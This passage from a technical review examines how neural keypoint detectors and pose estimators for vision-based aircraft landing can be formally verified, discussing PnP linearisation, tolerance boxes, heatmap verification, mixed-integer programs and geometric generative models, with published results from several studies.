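Luo and colleagues had no verifier for this joint form, which is why they replaced the polytope with a box of independent intervals ±τⱼ inside it. Many boxes fit, because one keypoint can have more room if another has less. The team chose the one that maximises

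w₁·(τ₁·τ₂·…·τ₂ₖ) + w₂·min τⱼ,

where K is the number of keypoints and the τⱼ are whole numbers of pixels. The product is proportional to the volume of the box. The second term, weighted five times as heavily, rewards boxes whose smallest tolerance is as large as possible, so that no keypoint ends up with an interval too narrow to verify. In the results, most keypoints on the airliner got similar horizontal and vertical tolerances. A few had more room in one direction because an error in that direction affects the pose less.

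The runway example shows how much the box loses. Take the two near corners at 3,000 m with known attitude, and allow 200 m of range error and 4.5 m of sideways error. With e_L and e_R again as the horizontal errors of the two corners, the exchange rates give

|e_R − e_L| ≤ 2 and |e_L + e_R|/2 ≤ 3.

These limits enclose an area of 24 square pixels in the plane of e_L and e_R. A box with half-widths τ_L and τ_R fits inside this area only if τ_L + τ_R ≤ 2, so the largest box has both half-widths equal to one pixel. It covers 4 square pixels, a sixth of that area.

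The range limit alone determines this box. If the sideways tolerance doubled to 9 m, the joint area would double to 48 square pixels, but the box would still cover only 4 square pixels, so the network's developers would gain nothing from the looser landing requirement. It therefore helps to check which inequality the box touches before negotiating over tolerances.

The designer can avoid the loss by independently limiting the midpoint to ±3 pixels and the width to ±2 pixels, which covers the whole 24 square pixels. In the general case, the corresponding quantities are the six components of M·δv, which are weighted sums of the network's outputs. If the network outputs coordinates directly, a verifier could therefore in principle bound these components instead of the corners. Networks that output heatmaps need a different technique, which Luo and Liu provide.

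Adding keypoints would reduce the effect of random noise on the pose, but it would not widen the box. In the simulation by Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, the along-track protection level at 1 km fell from over 400 m with four corners to below 26 m with 30 keypoints along the runway. That gain depends on the errors being independent, so that they partly cancel, and on the extra measurements making a bad keypoint easier to detect. A box has to allow for every keypoint being wrong in the most harmful direction at once. Each of 30 keypoints has less influence on the pose than each of four corners, but more of them can be wrong together, so the pixel tolerance per keypoint stays about the same.

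### Where the linear map fails

M gives the slope of PnP at the true corners, but the actual relation is curved. In the two-corner example, the linear limit of 2 pixels allows the threshold to appear 28 pixels wide instead of 30. The range formula then gives 90,000/28, or about 3,214 m. This error of 214 m exceeds the 200 m tolerance even though the corners are within theirs. When the threshold appears too wide, the linear limit is too strict, since a width of 32 pixels gives an error of only 187 m. The true limits on the width error are −1.88 and +2.14 pixels.

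A proof based on the linear set can therefore be valid for the corners while the pose is still outside its tolerance. The verifier's result is still correct in that case, because it shows only that the corners stay within the set that the designer supplied. Luo and Liu's soundness theorem likewise covers keypoint errors, and the step from those errors to the pose still relies on the linear approximation.

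Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the derived set may be too large. Their remedy is a scaling factor κ, which tightens the condition for the box to

κ·|P|·τ ≤ b.

With κ = 1.5, every tolerance shrinks by about a third. For the range in the two-corner example, the formula shows that the smallest sufficient κ is 1 + r, where r is the tolerance as a fraction of the true distance. With a tolerance of 200 m at 3,000 m, r is 1/15, so κ must be at least 1.07. A full pose has no simple formula for κ, so the team tests several values and checks how often the pose exceeds its tolerance. A factor chosen this way adds a margin but doesn't prove that the pose will stay within tolerance in untested cases.

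A designer who needs a proof has to either bound the curvature or keep the exact projection equations. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, keep the exact equations when they describe the set of poses compatible with uncertain keypoints. *Perception with Guarantees* avoids PnP.

### Bad geometry and missing corners

The linear map also becomes unreliable when G_ξξ is nearly singular. G is then almost flat in some direction around its minimum, so very different poses fit the corners almost equally well. A tiny corner error can move the minimum a long way, which makes the entries of M very large and the tolerances very small.

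In the extreme case, all the keypoints lie on a single line. The camera could then circle that line, turning to keep the view the same, without changing the keypoints' positions in the image. A runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long comes close to this. The confusion between roll and sideways movement in the example above is a mild form of the same problem, and it gets worse with narrower runways and greater distances.

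Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that PnP becomes sensitive to small errors in the corner positions at low altitude. They report that standard solvers work in practice for approach angles of at least 1°. A normal 3° descent meets this condition, but the shallow final part of a flare may not. Theau and Ducoffe also list coplanar keypoints among the arrangements that can make PnP ill-conditioned, and the corners of a flat runway are always coplanar.

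If a corner is hidden, the remaining three give six equations for six unknowns. Several poses can then fit the three points perfectly, and there is no misfit to show that a corner is wrong. Theau and Ducoffe's pipeline doesn't attempt PnP with fewer than four corners, and their evaluation counts such a failure as an error of 5,000 m. If the attitude is known, only three unknowns remain, and each keypoint supplies two equations. Two keypoints are then enough, according to *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), provided that their arrangement isn't degenerate. If a system continues with fewer corners, its specification needs a separate, tighter tolerance for each set of corners that may remain visible, because M is different for each set.

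M also assumes that the software finds the true minimum of G, which real solvers don't always do. Theau and Ducoffe gave the same predicted corners to two solvers, whose median position errors were 201 m and 238 m. With the dataset's own corner labels, the medians were almost identical, so the solvers differ mainly when the corners are inconsistent with each other. Shoouri and colleagues combined two algorithms, one for position and one for orientation, because neither was better at both. The sensitivity analysis for a pipeline like theirs would have to cover the combination that runs on the aircraft.

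### How well the approximation held in tests

Luo and colleagues tested their boxes on 3,000 images of the parked airliner. For each image they took 5,000 random vertices of the box, which means that every coordinate was wrong by its full tolerance with a random sign. They then ran PnP and checked the pose. They repeated this for several values of κ and for pose tolerances between half and twice their base values. Converted into violations per million samples, the results are:

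| Scaling factor κ | 0.5 × base tolerance | 1 × | 1.5 × | 2 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1,022 | 3,404 | 11,661 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 7 | 113 | 110 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without extra scaling (κ = 1), about one sample in a thousand exceeded the base tolerance, and more than one in a hundred exceeded the doubled tolerance. This is expected, because a larger tolerance allows larger keypoint errors, where the linear map is less accurate. The team concludes that a successful verification makes the pose robust "with high probability".

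However, the test is weaker than its 15 million samples make it seem, because a 46-dimensional box has about 70 trillion vertices and the errors largely cancel at nearly all of them. If all 46 coordinates contributed equally to one pose component, random signs would typically produce only about 15% of the permitted error. By construction, no vertex can break the tolerance under the linear map, so every violation in the table comes from curvature or from a solver that found a wrong minimum. Violations still occurred, mostly far from the worst combinations, which suggests that the linear map can be quite inaccurate at these tolerances.

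A better test would use 12 vertices per image instead of 5,000. For each of the six pose components, the signs in the corresponding row of M show which combination of errors shifts that component most in each direction. Curvature could put the true worst case elsewhere, so this would not be a proof, but it would test the box where the linear map predicts the least margin.

The diagonal of the table also shows how far the pose can exceed its tolerance. The box depends only on the ratio of the tolerance to κ, so the entries 1,022, 113 and 1 belong to the same box. About one sample in 1,000 exceeded the box's design tolerance, one in 9,000 exceeded it by more than half, and one in a million exceeded twice that tolerance. For a component that could cause a crash, a violation at twice the tolerance matters more than many small ones.

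Raising the scaling factor κ from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the share of images with acceptable clean estimates that could be verified from 55.0% to 16.9%. Both results used the base pose tolerance and images with two objects pasted in away from the aircraft. The network and the images were the same, so the whole drop comes from the smaller intervals.

Luo and colleagues also measured how many of the tolerated pose errors the box excludes. They drew random pose errors within the tolerance, projected the keypoints from each wrong pose and checked whether all of them stayed inside their intervals. At the base tolerance with κ = 1, all the keypoints stayed inside for only about one pose error in 33,000. They attribute this mainly to the use of independent intervals. The figure probably exaggerates the loss for a real network, because a change of pose moves all keypoints together, which independent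 intervals handle worst, and a network's errors may be less coordinated.

None of these percentages carries over to a runway. The 23 keypoints are spread over an airliner's body, wings and tail, and they determine roll and distance much better than the four corners of a narrow, flat strip. On the other hand, a landing needs tolerances far below the study's base value of 10° for roll, and the linear map is more accurate for smaller tolerances. Finding the κ that a landing system needs would require repeating the test with runway corners, at several distances and with the solver used on board.

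## Can a keypoint detector be proved to stay within its tolerance?

A tolerance for each keypoint, or a polytope for all of them together, defines the set Y of acceptable outputs that the verifier checks against. If the network outputs coordinates directly, ordinary output bounds can be enough. Many keypoint detectors produce heatmaps instead, and converting heatmaps to coordinates complicates the proof.

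### From heatmap to coordinate

A heatmap detector produces one grid of scores per keypoint. A high score means the keypoint is probably at that pixel. Developers create each training target by placing a small Gaussian bump at the labelled position in an otherwise empty grid, then train the network to reproduce these targets.

There are two common ways to read a coordinate from the scores. Argmax simply picks the pixel with the highest score. The alternative is a weighted average of all pixel positions. A softmax turns the scores sₚ into positive weights that add up to 1,

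wₚ = exp(sₚ) / Σ_q exp(s_q),

and the horizontal coordinate is Σₚ wₚ·uₚ, where uₚ is the column of pixel p. The average can fall between two pixels, whereas argmax always returns a whole pixel.

The two readings differ most when a heatmap has a second peak. If 90% of the weight is at column 20 and 10% is at column 50, argmax returns 20 and the average returns 23. If noise changes the split to 45% and 55%, argmax jumps to 50, while the average moves to 36.5, where there is no peak. A parallel runway or a taxiway could plausibly cause a second peak.

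If the detector picks its keypoint by argmax, a verifier has to find which pixels could have the highest score. Suppose it bounds pixel A's score between 4 and 6, pixel B's between 3 and 5, and pixel C's between 0 and 2. C always scores lower than A, so only A or B could have the highest score. The detector stays within tolerance if both are close enough to the true keypoint.

Standard verification tools don't accept this condition directly. They usually prove lists of linear inequalities that must all hold, such as "A scores higher than C and higher than D". With a tolerance of one pixel in each direction, any one of nine pixels may have the highest score, so the condition needs an "or", which such a list can't express.

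### A landing detector that may not move at all

Requiring one particular pixel to score highest avoids the problem. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues at Imperial College London, Boeing and Safe Intelligence did this for a prototype landing network from Boeing in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023).

The network locates 16 points on the runway: its four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. PnP then computes the pose. The software shrinks the camera images from 4000 × 3096 pixels to 112 × 112 and converts them to greyscale before the network receives them. The network is a U-Net, a design that condenses the image in stages and then expands it, with extra connections that carry fine detail from the condensing stages to the expanding ones. It has 75 layers, about 2 million trainable parameters and about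 1.6 million nonlinear elements.

The specification is

for all x in X and every keypoint i, keyᵢ(f(x)) = keyᵢ(f(x₀)),

where keyᵢ is the pixel with the highest score in heatmap i. This is a stability specification with a tolerance of zero. It can still hold for a whole range of images, because an argmax coordinate stays exactly the same until another pixel overtakes the winner. In each of the 16 heatmaps, the winning pixel has to beat 12,543 others.

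Kouvaros and colleagues extended VENUS, the verifier later used for the camera-motion proofs, to handle the U-Net's branching structure. The extended version first computes fast, loose bounds. These identify many ReLUs whose input never changes sign, so the slower, more precise method can skip them.

The team chose 20 images at random and gave VENUS three hours for each problem:

| Perturbation | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
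|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast ±0.05% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast ±0.5% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast ±5% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise up to 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise up to 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise up to 10⁻³ | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels in an 8-bit image. Proving that no keypoint moves over that range for 16 of 20 images is a substantial result. The noise proofs are much weaker in practice. Noise of 10⁻⁸ is less than a hundred-thousandth of a grey level, far below anything a camera records. VENUS produced no proofs for noise of 10⁻³, about a quarter of a grey level.

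The difference arises largely because a brightness set has one dimension and a noise set for this network has 12,544. Restricting the noise to small areas around the keypoints helped considerably. The network was robust on every tested image with areas of size 2 and noise of up to 0.01, but on none with areas of size 64.

The counterexamples are hard to judge because a tolerance of zero rejects small and large moves alike. Two images failed under a brightness change of an eighth of a grey level, possibly because two neighbouring heatmap pixels had almost equal scores. But even a move of one heatmap pixel can matter, since each covers about 36 × 28 camera pixels. With the 60° field of view of the LARD images, shifting all the keypoints by one heatmap pixel would correspond to about 3 m sideways at a distance of 280 m and 31 m at 3,000 m.

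Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to introduce pose errors in service, because many of the counterexamples look identical to the original image. They didn't run the keypoint errors through PnP, so the size of the resulting pose errors is unknown. In *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), an interview published by the Imperial research group SAIL, Panagiotis Kouvaros names larger networks, more realistic perturbations and specifications for the whole system as the next steps.

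### Groups of pixels as classes

Luo and colleagues start from a pose tolerance, which gives each keypoint its own horizontal and vertical interval. They merge all the acceptable pixels into a single class, so that the requirement "one of these pixels has the highest score" becomes a condition that standard tools accept.

They do this with a substitute network. It keeps the part of the detector that computes the scores, but replaces the softmax and the weighted average with average pooling. Pooling divides each heatmap into rectangular patches and replaces every patch with its mean score. If a keypoint may be off by τ pixels horizontally, the patches are

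s = 2τ + 1

pixels wide, and the same formula gives their height. The software adds padding at the edge of the heatmap so that one patch is centred exactly on the true keypoint. This patch contains all the acceptable pixels and no others. The specification then says that its mean must be higher than every other patch's, which is the same form as for a classifier. With a tolerance of one pixel in each direction, pooling reduces a heatmap of 64 × 64 pixels to about 480 classes.

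But the network on the aircraft doesn't use pooling, so a proof about the substitute is useful only if it also holds for that network. Luo and colleagues prove that it does, assuming that each heatmap, after the softmax, has a single peak and is symmetric about the horizontal and vertical axes through it. The patch with the highest mean is then the one whose centre is closest to the peak. If the correct patch has the highest mean, the peak must lie within the tolerance. Symmetry also makes the weighted average coincide with the peak, so the result covers detectors that use either one as the keypoint.

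Without symmetry, the substitute can be right while the real detector is wrong. Take a row of six pixels with the scores

5, 5, 5, 0, 9, 0.

The true keypoint is at the second pixel and the tolerance is one pixel, so the patches are the first three pixels and the last three. Their means are 5 and 3. The substitute selects the correct patch, but argmax returns the fifth pixel, which is three pixels off.

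The team checked the assumption by measuring the skewness and spread of heatmaps from 3,000 original and 4,000 altered images, and the distances between their mean, median and peak. The heatmaps were mostly symmetric with a single peak. This is reasonable evidence for typical images, but a proof has to cover every blend in the convex hull, including the least typical. When a keypoint jumps from one place to another, the heatmap probably has two competing peaks along the way, so the assumption is most doubtful where a failure would occur. The team ran this check on the larger of the study's two networks, but most of the verified rates are for the smaller one.

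The smaller network, which locates the 23 keypoints on the parked airliner, takes images of 64 × 64 pixels and has about 657,000 parameters. The table gives verified rates without the extra scaling factor for PnP's curvature, as shares of the images with an acceptable pose estimate before any change:

| Perturbation | Base tolerance (10°; 4, 4 and 20 m) | 1.5 × base tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects beside the aircraft | 55.0% | 88.5% |
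| Four objects beside the aircraft | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Two objects overlapping the aircraft | 42.2% | 74.1% |
| Four objects overlapping the aircraft | 28.0% | 50.4% |
| Brightness ±2 of 255 | 56.0% | 88.5% |
| Contrast ±1% | 56.0% | 87.4% |

Unless something covers the aircraft, the type of disturbance has almost no effect on how often the proof succeeds. The tolerance matters far more, and raising it by half increases the success rate by about 30 percentage points. Most proofs therefore seem to fail because the method divides the pose tolerance among 46 independent coordinates, which leaves a narrow interval for each.

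The larger network, based on the standard ResNet-18 design, has about 12 million parameters and takes images of 256 × 256 pixels. At 1.5 times the base tolerance, Luo and colleagues verified 93.5% of the images with small disturbances away from the aircraft and 94.0% with disturbances on its keypoints. The proofs took about 5 minutes per image on average for disturbances away from the aircraft and 26 minutes for those on its keypoints.

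This network has six times as many parameters as Boeing's U-Net, which VENUS couldn't verify under noise of a quarter of a grey level, so network size alone doesn't determine whether verification succeeds. In the ResNet-18 test, X contains all blends of the original image and four altered copies, so it has only four free quantities. Each altered copy differs from the original by one square of 3 × 3 random pixels, a much smaller disturbance than a pasted-in truck.

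Luo and colleagues criticise the earlier study for being limited to very slight perturbations. This is fair for noise, but not for brightness. If the U-Net's pixel values run from 0 to 1, the earlier study's brightness range was about six times as wide as that of Luo and colleagues, and the U-Net had to meet a tolerance of zero.

### All keypoints in one program

Independent intervals also discard information about how keypoint errors occur together. Luo and Liu keep it by searching for a failure of the whole set of keypoints at once, using a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

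The search needs a description of the heatmaps that the network can produce. Bound propagation supplies it in the form

Z = C + α₁G₁ + α₂G₂ + … + αₘGₘ, with every αₖ between −1 and 1.

C contains the scores at the centre of the range for all 23 heatmaps, and each Gₖ is a pattern of changes to those scores. This set is called a zonotope, and like other output bounds, it may include scores the network cannot produce. A single αₖ can change many heatmaps at once, so the zonotope preserves some of the dependence between keypoints.

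The program then looks for values of αₖ and a vector of keypoint errors δv such that δv lies outside the acceptable polytope P·δv ≤ b and, in every heatmap, the pixel at the erroneous position has the highest score.

An error vector is outside the polytope if it violates at least one row of the inequality. The program expresses this "at least one" with a switch rᵢ for each row, which is either 0 or 1:

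r₁ + r₂ + … ≥ 1,

(P·δv)ᵢ ≥ bᵢ + ε − M·(1 − rᵢ).

Here ε is a tiny positive number and M is a large one. If rᵢ is 1, the last term vanishes and the errors must violate row i. If rᵢ is 0, subtracting M makes the constraint so loose that it has no effect.

To encode the condition on the scores, the program assigns each pixel of every heatmap a variable that is 1 at the position v* + δv and 0 elsewhere. These variables make it possible to express the score at that position while δv is still undetermined. That score must be at least as high as the score of every pixel that the keypoint could occupy in some acceptable combination. The program doesn't need to compare it with the remaining pixels, because if one of them scored higher, the actual prediction would be there, which would also be a violation.

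If the program has no solution, no heatmap in the zonotope leads to an unacceptable combination of keypoints. Because the zonotope contains every heatmap the network can produce from images in X, this proves the specification without any assumption about the shape of the heatmaps. If the program has a solution, the result is undecided, because the solution may be a heatmap that no image in X produces.

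A small example shows the benefit. Take the two near corners of a runway with the limits used earlier, |e_L + e_R|/2 ≤ 4 and |e_R − e_L| ≤ 2. Suppose a single α controls both heatmaps, and only three positions in each are serious candidates:

| Horizontal error of the candidate | Score in both heatmaps |
|---|---|
| 0 pixels | −3α |
| 2 pixels | 1 |
| 4 pixels | 3α |

As α rises from −1 to 1, both corners move from 0 to 2 and then to 4 pixels. Independent checks fail because an equal split allows each corner only 1 pixel. Applying the joint limits to separate output bounds also fails, because those bounds allow one corner to be 0 pixels off and the other 4, which breaks the limit on the difference. That combination requires α ≤ −1/3 in one heatmap and α ≥ 1/3 in the other. Both heatmaps share the same α, so the program has no solution, which proves the specification.

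In a real network, each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative typically adds a new αₖ. With many of these added, the heatmaps in the zonotope can vary more independently than the real ones do.

The full program for 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64 pixels has about 94,000 variables that must be 0 or 1, and it could take very long to solve. Luo and Liu therefore first remove every pixel that can't have the highest score, using the comparison of bounds that eliminated pixel C. With four objects beside the aircraft and the full tolerance, this leaves 53 of these variables on average. With four objects overlapping the aircraft, it leaves about 820, because the scores vary more and fewer pixels can be ruled out. The average time per image rises from 36 seconds to almost four minutes.

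### Proved, failed or undecided

Luo and Liu tested the smaller network from the 2024 study on 200 images at four pose tolerances. With one object beside the aircraft, the joint method proved that the network stayed within the full tolerance for 99.5% of the eligible images, compared with 47.5% for independent checks. At half the tolerance, the rates were 99.0% and 0%. At a tenth, they were 10.3% and 0%, although random sampling found no failure in 88.7%.

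The eligible images are again those within tolerance before any change. Counting all 200 gives a clearer picture:

| Pose tolerance | Already outside tolerance | Sampling found a failure | Undecided | Proved by joint method | Proved by independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (10°; 4, 4 and 20 m) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 199 | 95 |
| Half | 2 | 0 | 2 | 196 | 0 |
| One fifth | 10 | 0 | 54 | 136 | 0 |
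| One tenth | 103 | 11 | 76 | 10 | 0 |

"Undecided" here means undecided by the joint method. At a tenth of the tolerance, ordinary inaccuracy is the largest problem. More than half of the images fail without any perturbation, so a better verifier could not help with them.

It could help with the 76 undecided images if the network is robust on them, as sampling suggests it mostly is. With one object, X is the line of blends between the original photograph and the altered one, and 100 random points cover a line fairly densely. Any failure would have to be confined to short stretches between the samples. With four objects, X has four dimensions, so 100 samples are much weaker evidence.

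Luo and Liu's contrast tests suggest that slack in the zonotope, their explanation for the gap between proof and sampling, isn't the only cause. If it were, nearly every eligible image should become provable for a small enough perturbation, because output bounds tighten as the input set shrinks. At a tenth of the tolerance, the joint method proved 8 of 97 images for contrast changes of up to 1%, and only 11 for changes of up to 0.05%, which is at most about an eighth of a grey level. Sampling found no failure in 92 of the 97.

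At a fifth of the tolerance, the same reduction in contrast raised the number of proofs from 123 to 143 of 190, which leaves a quarter of the eligible images unproved. Something other than the size of the input set must limit the method at tight tolerances. The published counts don't show what it is, but the question matters for landing. Splitting X into smaller pieces would be an obvious remedy if the cause were only slack, but these results give little reason to expect it to be enough.

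When objects overlap the aircraft, the gap between the number of images that pass sampling and the number proved appears at looser tolerances. With four overlapping objects and the full tolerance, sampling found no failure in any of the 126 eligible images, but the joint method proved only 65. Sampling may have missed failures in some of the other 61, since the samples cover this larger set of inputs only sparsely.

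The joint method is sometimes faster than independent checks. For one object beside the aircraft, it took 9 seconds on average at a tenth of the full tolerance, compared with 26 for independent checks. At the full tolerance, it took 12 seconds and the independent checks took 8. A tighter tolerance usually lets the program find a solution and stop early, whereas the substitute network has smaller patches and so more classes to compare. The joint method's short times at tight tolerances therefore mostly reflect quick "undecided" results, not quick proofs.

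### What carries over to a runway

The joint method would work for runway corners, because it only needs a heatmap detector and a polytope. But a verified rate of 99.5% at a sideways tolerance of 4 m is weak evidence about a landing, even if guidance allows the same 4 m, because what the verifier must prove depends on how many heatmap pixels those 4 m cover.

Suppose a camera with a 60° field of view shrinks its whole image to 64 × 64 pixels. At 3,000 m, one pixel corresponds to 54 m sideways, so a runway 45 m wide is less than one pixel across. No argmax detector could meet a 4 m tolerance at that distance, whether or not it is robust. With the same field of view, the 112 × 112 images of the Boeing prototype would still give only 31 m per pixel.

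Cropping to the runway solves much of this problem. A crop like Daedalean's is 128 pixels wide and spans three times the width of the runway's bounding box. For a 45 m runway seen from the centreline, each pixel then covers about 1 m across the runway, so a 4 m shift is almost 4 pixels at any distance. A crop can't add detail that the camera didn't record, but within that limit it makes the tolerance large enough to verify.

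Such a crop has four times as many pixels as the images in the airliner study, but four corners need only four heatmaps instead of 23. If the heatmaps are the same size as the crop, the joint program starts with about 66,000 zero-or-one variables for the pixels, compared with 94,000 in the airliner study, so the optimisation should be manageable. Computing tight bounds for a network accurate enough to land with is likely to be harder.

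Distance along the approach is hard to estimate accurately even with a crop. The runway is about 43 pixels wide in the crop, so a one-pixel error in the width changes the estimated distance by 2.3%, or 70 m at 3,000 m. Argmax can cause an error of this size by rounding both corners to whole pixels. A system that needs a better distance estimate from the corners has to locate them between pixels, for example with a weighted average. The joint program covers only argmax, and the pooling proof covers the weighted average only if the heatmaps are symmetric. A proof without that assumption would need bounds on the softmax, which some newer verifiers can compute.

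The proofs would also have to cover larger disturbances to match the changes in light on a real approach. At a fifth of the full tolerance, widening the brightness range from 1 to 2 grey levels reduced the joint method's proofs from 137 to 121 of 190 eligible images and doubled the time per image. The U-Net results suggest that robustness can be proved over wider brightness ranges for some networks, but that study used only 20 images and didn't measure pose errors.

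For much larger networks, sound proofs of this kind may remain infeasible for some time, and designers may have to accept statistical guarantees. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, 2026) provides such guarantees for YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. The method estimates the range of the network's outputs from samples and formally verifies only the later step that removes duplicate boxes.

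## Can the pose error be bounded directly from the image?

The keypoint proofs all start from one photograph and cover small changes to it. An aircraft on approach will almost never be in exactly the position from which that photograph was taken, and the proof leaves open what the network does a few metres further on. Yasser Shoukry's group at the University of California, Irvine, has worked on this gap by modelling how the camera forms the image of the runway. If C(ξ) is the image that the model draws for pose ξ, and p̂ is the pose estimator, the specification becomes

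for all ξ in Ξ, ‖p̂(C(ξ)) − ξ‖ ≤ ε,

where Ξ is a whole region of poses. The input set now contains the runway as seen from everywhere in Ξ, but only as the model draws it.

### Drawing the runway with a network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, first applied the idea to a network that steers directly from the image without estimating a pose. Their camera produces black-and-white images of a runway reduced to its two sidelines. A pixel is 1 if a sideline crosses it and 0 otherwise. They wanted to write this drawing step as a ReLU network so that a standard verifier could treat drawing and steering as one network from the aircraft's state to a steering command.

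A ReLU network cannot compute projection exactly, because projection divides by distance and ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by the image coordinates of a sideline's two end points, which puts the division outside the network. They also supply one product of these coordinates as an extra input. The network then only has to determine which pixels the line crosses, which it can do by comparing signs. Two nonzero numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and a ReLU network can compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each sideline takes 68 ReLUs per pixel, or about 17,400 for a 16 × 16 image.

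The property they checked is that the aircraft never enters a given unsafe state, which in the test is a pitch angle of 1 radian (57°) at a height of 200 m and 800 m along the runway axis. The simulated aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s and always points towards the runway, so the network controls only the pitch rate. The verification has three steps:

1. Divide the states into 16³ = 4,096 cells, each one pixel wide in three of the image coordinates.
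2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft can be 0.1 seconds later if its command differs by at most μ from the command at the cell's centre. A model checker then searches 20 such steps for a path to the unsafe state.
3. Use a neural network verifier to check that the command really stays within μ of its central value throughout each cell.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tried seven values of μ from 0.1 to 1.1 and used 1.1 for the last step. The verifier took 76 seconds per cell on average, which would add up to about three and a half days for all 4,096 cells. They report that the network is safe.

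This was an early demonstration that a proof can connect aircraft positions to steering commands through the camera, but the property is weak. Twenty steps cover two seconds, or 50 m of flight. A μ of 1.1 radians per second lets the pitch rate differ from its central value by 63° per second, so the proof rules out one extreme state without showing that the aircraft lands well. It also doesn't bound pose error, because this system doesn't estimate pose.

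### An error bound from the size of a cell

A year later, the same two researchers turned to the pose itself. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) estimate four numbers (sideways position, height, distance and pitch) from images that also show other objects.

They again divide the states into cells. For each cell, they bound the output of the drawing network to find every pixel that the runway could cover from there, and these pixels form a mask. In flight, the system applies each mask to the camera image, deleting everything outside the mask. It then uses the standard Hough transform to describe the remaining lines by their angle and distance from the image's origin, and looks for the cell whose permitted range of angles and distances fits. An unverified network estimates the pose from the masked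 image. The system uses this estimate if it lies in the selected cell, and the centre of the cell otherwise.

The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the unproved network. Let the cells be cubes in the four image coordinates with half-width δ. Two points in the same cell differ by at most 2δ in each coordinate, so the straight-line distance between them is at most √4 · 2δ = 4δ. If the pose changes by at most L_h for each unit of change in the image coordinates, then

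‖ξ̂ − ξ‖ ≤ 4·L_h·δ.

L_h is the largest change in pose per pixel anywhere in the region. One pixel corresponds to a much larger change in range at long distance, so a single L_h for the whole approach would have to hold at the farthest point. For the same reason, distant cells must be much smaller in the image to give the same bound in metres.

The experiment used a model runway 0.2 m wide and 0.3 m long and an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness and so record mainly edges. Computing the masks took about 20 minutes for each of 27 cells. The camera then recorded 1,320 frames. Santa Cruz and Shoukry discuss two of them, with errors of 0.0777 and 0.045 in a norm that mixes metres and radians. A standard line detector without the masks found several false lines in one of these two frames.

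They state that both errors are below the bound but give no value for L_h. The cells cover heights of 0.8 to 1 m, distances of 1.6 to 1.8 m and pitch angles of 0.5 to 0.7 radians, with δ = 0.1. If δ refers to these quantities directly, L_h is 1 and the bound is 0.4. The diagonal of the tested region is only 0.35, so any answer inside the region would have satisfied the bound. The experiment is better evidence for the masks than for the accuracy of the certified estimate.

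### A trained estimator with a bound on all six numbers

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, by Santa Cruz, Shoukry and Mahmoud Elfar, extends the approach to the full pose and to real threshold markings, modelled as 19 polygons with 76 corners in total. A geometric generative model is a network that draws images of the target. It needs no training because all its constants follow from the camera and the target's shape. It turns a pixel on if the pixel lies on the inner side of every edge of at least one polygon. The team uses these images to train an ordinary network that estimates the pose.

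To bound the error, they run the estimator at every pose on a grid with step η and record the largest error e. A true pose between grid points is at most η from the nearest one. If the image changes by at most L_D per unit of pose, and the estimate by at most L_E per unit of image change, the estimate differs by at most L_E·L_D·η from the one at the grid point. The true pose differs from the grid pose by up to η as well. Adding these terms gives

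‖ξ̂ − ξ‖ ≤ (a + η)·(L_D·L_E + 1) + e.

The extra term a, which allows for ambiguity, is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. If up to n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L_E·√n.

The team computed bounds for a slow-vehicle traffic sign and for runway markings scaled down to 0.3 × 0.1 m, with steps of 50 mm and 5°. The last row of the table shows, for comparison, the largest error of an "estimator" that ignores the image and always returns the centre of the pose region:

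| | Traffic sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error on the grid (e) | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
| Always answering with the centre | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

The bound for the sign is informative. For the runway, an estimate that ignores the image has a better guarantee than the trained network. An error of 2 m is also large relative to the distances in the runway region, which range from 1.2 to 4 m.

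Typical errors are much smaller than the bound, with a median of 128 mm on 10,000 random runway poses. The bound is so large because it depends on the worst of 5.8 million grid poses, and only 70 mm of it comes from the gaps between them. A network without the rare large errors would therefore lower the bound, but a finer grid would hardly help. On the same 10,000 poses, the most accurate PnP method had a median error of 23 mm, but it gave a usable answer for only 89% of them, while the trained network always gave one.

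The team's choice of L_D = 1 is also a problem. A black-and-white image jumps whenever a pixel flips, however small the movement, so strictly no finite L_D exists. A limit on how much the image changes over one grid step would be enough for the argument, though. With L_D = 1, a 5° step may change the image by at most 5, which means 25 pixels, since the norm of n flipped pixels is √n. But from 1.2 m, the model runway is about 130 pixels long in the study's camera. A 5° turn in the image plane moves its ends by almost 6 pixels, which flips far more than 25 pixels.

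The ambiguity term a is also uncertain. The team sets it to zero because no two grid poses gave the same image, but poses between the grid points still can. The published bounds are therefore estimates and have not yet been proved.

### The set of poses that fits one image

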